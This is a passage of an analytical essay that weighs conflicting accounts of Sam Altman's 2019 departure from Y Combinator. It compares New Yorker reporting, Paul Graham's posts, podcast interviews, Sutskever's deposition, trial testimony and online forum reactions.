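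The reporters named none of the people who complained. They said they had spoken to several YC founders and partners and had seen "contemporaneous materials", which presumably means messages or notes from the time. This is good support for what partners knew from their own experience, such as that they had complained to Graham or that Altman had told them he would be chairman. It is weaker support for what happened in the conversation with Altman, unless the partners were there, and the word "apparently" suggests that the reporters did not have a firm account of it. The evidence of Altman's resistance is mostly what Graham told other people.

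The remark about lying also reached the reporters through either someone other than Graham or a document. Farrow and Marantz did not specify which, and the difference matters a good deal because people can easily make a remark more pointed when they repeat it years later.

Altman told The New Yorker that he had not resisted leaving, and he has maintained in public and in recent depositions that YC never fired him. Graham told the magazine that the founders "didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and could only apply "moral pressure".

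If Graham is right about the founders' powers, they could not have fired Altman. But people can use moral pressure to push out someone they can't fire, so Graham's statement does little to show that Altman left freely. Altman has described how YC can influence people it doesn't control. In *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, Sataua (2026) quotes him explaining that YC could not give orders to the startups it invested in, only tell a founder that he was making a big mistake and hurting the community. Altman was not talking about his own departure, but a president who heard something similar from the couple who had chosen him would have found it hard to ignore.

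### Graham's replies on X

Soon after the article appeared, Graham denied its claim that he and Livingston had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him. He said he kept insisting on this because "it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions", not because he wanted to defend Altman.

Graham also explained where he thought the remark about lying came from. After Altman resigned, a YC partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders of the opposite, and must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". In another post he said that every YC president tends to report that the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had also done so and been mistaken. He said the founders had since learned to ask the partners themselves.

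This is a believable origin for the quotation, since a partner with a grievance might well remember the accusation and forget the milder alternative that came with it. But Graham described talking to one partner about one kind of assurance, while Farrow and Marantz reported a remark to "colleagues" about lying "all the time", so they may be describing different conversations. If the reporters have the harsher sentence in writing, Graham's explanation does not account for it.

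Even by Graham's account, some partners had been unhappy with Altman's leadership. The Journal had reported this in 2023, but Graham did not mention it in his May 2024 statement.

Gruber pointed out that Graham had denied removing Altman without ever calling him honest or trustworthy, which would have carried "tremendous weight". Later in April, as the trial of Musk's lawsuit began, Graham came a little closer to doing so. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that Altman was not "qualitatively different" from other powerful people in Silicon Valley, and that he didn't think Altman was less honest than Musk. The comparison with Musk is a much weaker endorsement than Graham's 2014 description of Altman as "fundamentally benevolent", though Graham may have compared the two men because he was writing about a trial between them.

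### What Livingston, Graham and Altman said on a podcast

A few weeks before the New Yorker article, Graham had given a longer account on The Social Radars, a podcast that Livingston hosts with Carolynn Levy, a YC lawyer who had once represented Altman's startup Loopt. In the episode, *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026), they treated the claim that YC had fired Altman as a famous "lie". None of them was likely to argue the other side, but the episode is valuable as a first-hand account because Livingston had led the conversation with Altman in 2019.

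Graham said his mistake was not telling Altman, when recruiting him, that he could work only on YC. Livingston said she had been sad that Altman was so distracted by other projects, and that YC felt like a "barefoot child" that didn't get much love. She understood why AI had drawn him away, and agreed that it had turned out to be "a huge deal".

According to the couple, a press release then announced that OpenAI was now a for-profit company with Altman as chief executive, and they decided to have a "heart to heart" with him. They told him he couldn't do both jobs and asked whether he agreed that YC needed a successor. He said he totally agreed. The couple said they would have been "psyched" if he had found someone else to run OpenAI instead.

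This supports the Journal's report that Altman's growing commitment to OpenAI had caused resentment at YC, and adds that Livingston was among those who felt neglected. The couple did not mention any complaint from the partners about his honesty or explain the promised chairmanship.

The episode bears on the argument over the word "fired". Graham told a story from about 2015 in which Altman had been planning to "fire" the investor Peter Thiel, who had an unpaid, part-time role at YC and rarely came in. Graham explained that by "fire" he meant telling Thiel that YC might stop listing him on its website. If that counts as firing, the word could reasonably also cover telling a president that YC needs to replace him. But if the couple's account is right, Altman had a choice, which Thiel apparently would not have had.

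Altman had appeared on The Social Radars himself in 2025. Livingston and Levy asked him in detail about his dismissal from OpenAI, but nobody raised his departure from YC. He called his time as president "mostly great", talked about fighting investors on behalf of startups, and said founders still expressed their gratitude to him. Livingston then turned to OpenAI.

People on a friendly podcast tend to avoid awkward subjects, so the omission is weak evidence about why he left. Livingston's warmth is slightly stronger evidence, because it fits her account of a disappointed friend asking him to choose better than the idea that she had removed him for constantly lying to her. But she could have forgiven him in the six years since, and YC's stake in OpenAI gave her a reason to stay on good terms with him.

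### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the differences between these accounts and Graham's 2024 statement can be reconciled. Altman could have agreed at once to give up the presidency and then stalled over when to leave or what title to keep. On the podcast he described himself as "extremely not a fighter", and people who dislike confrontation sometimes agree to things in a meeting that they resist afterward. Livingston could also have offered him a real choice between the two jobs while several partners hoped he would choose OpenAI.

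The order of events is harder to reconcile. Graham's 2024 statement makes sense if Livingston learned of the for-profit subsidiary privately. The podcast makes that less likely, because the couple remembered a press release going out before they decided to talk to Altman. YC announced Altman's departure before OpenAI announced the subsidiary, so the couple must be wrong about the press release and may also be wrong about what prompted the conversation.

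Farrow and Marantz date the partners' complaints to 2018 or earlier. They gave no date for the frank conversation, but if it came soon after the complaints, it preceded the subsidiary's announcement by months. There may have been two conversations, an early one about the complaints and a later one about choosing between jobs. That would reconcile much of the evidence, although none of the participants has described two conversations.

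Even then, Graham's account of the remark on lying contradicts Farrow and Marantz's report that partners complained to him before the founders spoke to Altman. His account makes sense only if he believed, until after Altman resigned, that the partners were happy. He can't have believed that if several of them had already come to him with serious complaints.

The reporters' evidence seems stronger on this point. They had several sources and some documents, and a partner is unlikely to forget complaining about the firm's president to one of its founders. Graham was recalling events from about seven years earlier and may have forgotten the complaints, in which case his memory is a poor basis for calling the article false.

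Graham is a better witness to his own motives. Partners who complained and then saw Altman leave would naturally conclude that their complaints had caused it, even if Livingston was thinking mainly about Altman's absences. But according to Farrow and Marantz, Graham privately gave the partners' mistrust as the reason. If that is accurate, he has given two incompatible accounts of why Altman left. His 2024 claim that he and Livingston "didn't want him to leave" would also be hard to believe, unless they thought Altman could win the partners back by giving YC his full attention.

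### Sworn testimony about the exit

Musk's lawsuit produced some testimony about YC, but it is better evidence of who had heard that Altman was pushed out than of whether he was. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever answered questions about a 52-page memo he had sent to three OpenAI directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, before they dismissed Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had written on the memo's second page that Altman was "pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". He listed "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other", and concluded that Altman had not managed YC well.

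OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever how he knew. He said he had heard it from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap or tried to verify the story. Later in the deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

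The memo is therefore very weak evidence about 2019. Its complaint about too many projects matches what Livingston said on the podcast, but anyone who knew Altman at YC could have noticed those projects. Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying at OpenAI, but the faults he listed for YC were mostly management failings.

The 2023 board voted before the Post published its story about YC, but Sutskever had already given the directors a version of the same claim. A director who believed that YC had pushed Altman out for similar behavior might have been quicker to see such behavior at OpenAI. This makes the complaints at the two organizations somewhat less independent than the pattern argument requires. The effect is probably small, since Sutskever's memo was mainly about events at OpenAI and the directors also had their own experiences to draw on.

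In her 2024 interview, Toner presented the YC story as something that reporting since November had revealed. But if she had read the memo, she had seen the claim before reporters published it. She may have cited the press because the memo was still confidential.

At the jury trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed so many people who had accused Altman of deception that the judge told him he had made his point, The Ringer reported. When Molo tried to bring up the New Yorker profile, she quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court*. Bloomberg Government reported that when Altman was asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that." He also admitted that he had not told the truth on every occasion in his life, but neither statement helps to settle what happened at YC.

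### Readers on Hacker News and LessWrong

The Hacker News thread on the article drew more than 900 comments, and Farrow joined it to answer questions. One user was amazed that the thread was far down the list of stories while an old article about how eels reproduce had six times as many points.

Some readers took the YC passage as confirmation of what they already believed. One quoted the sentences about the partners' complaints and found them believable, given Livingston's reputation as YC's judge of character. Another thought that two YC partners, Dalton Caldwell and Michael Seibel, still showed some of the old frustration in their videos whenever Altman came up. These impressions add little to the reporting. A viewer who has just read that the partners were frustrated is likely to see frustration in the videos, and Seibel had publicly thanked Altman in 2019.

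The article did not persuade everyone that Altman was untrustworthy. One reader told Farrow that it had made him "like Sam Altman a lot more", and credited the amount of evidence Farrow had assembled. He saw Altman as someone attempting something very difficult under great pressure and still making the important choices. He seems to have cared more about whether Altman could do the job than about the complaints of people who had worked with him.

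Another user raised the article's handling of anonymous sources, citing a sentence about something Altman had reportedly said to Murati. Farrow and Marantz had attributed the remark to "someone with knowledge of the conversation" in the middle of the sentence and noted in parentheses that Altman did not remember it. The user asked whether readers should infer from this placement that the reporters were confident in the claim, or whether they had chosen it only for prose rhythm.

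The same question applies to the YC passage, which states the partners' complaints as fact and describes the sources only in the following paragraph. Farrow said in the thread that the first closing meeting, held to finalize the text, lasted nearly eight hours, with deliberation over every sentence. He also said that on one subject there was more "than is explicitly on the page". These comments suggest that he and Marantz chose words such as "apparently" deliberately, but they don't show how many people heard Graham's remark about lying.

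On LessWrong, one commenter thought the YC passage was the most interesting part of the article and took it as second-hand confirmation that YC had pushed Altman out for, basically, dishonesty. The commenter conceded that selective quotation could make the remark about lying sound worse than it was. But the commenter said that Graham had been cagey about the exit before, and that the claim that YC hadn't fired Altman now seemed "(maybe)" true only in the sense that the founders had no legal means to fire him. The commenter argued that the right response was to "reduce your trust in Paul Graham" as someone whose statements lead people to true beliefs.

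The argument works well against Graham's statement about legal power, which could be true and still leave a false impression. It works less well against his posts on X, where he flatly denied that the partners' distrust was the reason Altman left. If Farrow and Marantz are right, that denial was false. Critics who distrust Graham also have reason to doubt the most damaging sentence about Altman, because it came from Graham too. If he adjusts his story to his audience, he might have exaggerated Altman's lying when speaking to partners who were angry with Altman, just as he might have played it down in public.

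Other LessWrong users disagreed about how far to trust the reporters. One had seen journalists misrepresent situations he knew personally, and thought an alarming claim in the article could be an exaggerated version of tamer events. Another replied by citing Farrow's earlier investigations, including his work on Harvey Weinstein. A third spent about 15 minutes looking into Farrow's record and became slightly more cautious, but still thought deceptive behavior had most likely played a significant part in Altman's exit, though not necessarily the main one. That reading is reasonable because it also allows for the absences Livingston described.

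Some Hacker News users objected to the focus on Altman. One accepted that he had a long record of bad conduct but wrote that critiques of him dwell on "the face rather than the underlying mechanics", and that AI would threaten society and freedom with or without him. Another was tired of profiles of the same man and wanted reporters to examine whether Anthropic deserved its reputation as the ethical AI company.

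In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus responded to the article by asking readers whether they would want Altman to decide alone about releasing a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. Marcus wants outside review of such decisions. His argument starts from Altman's character, but the first Hacker News user's objection suggests that it doesn't have to, because an honest chief executive could also misjudge a dangerous model.
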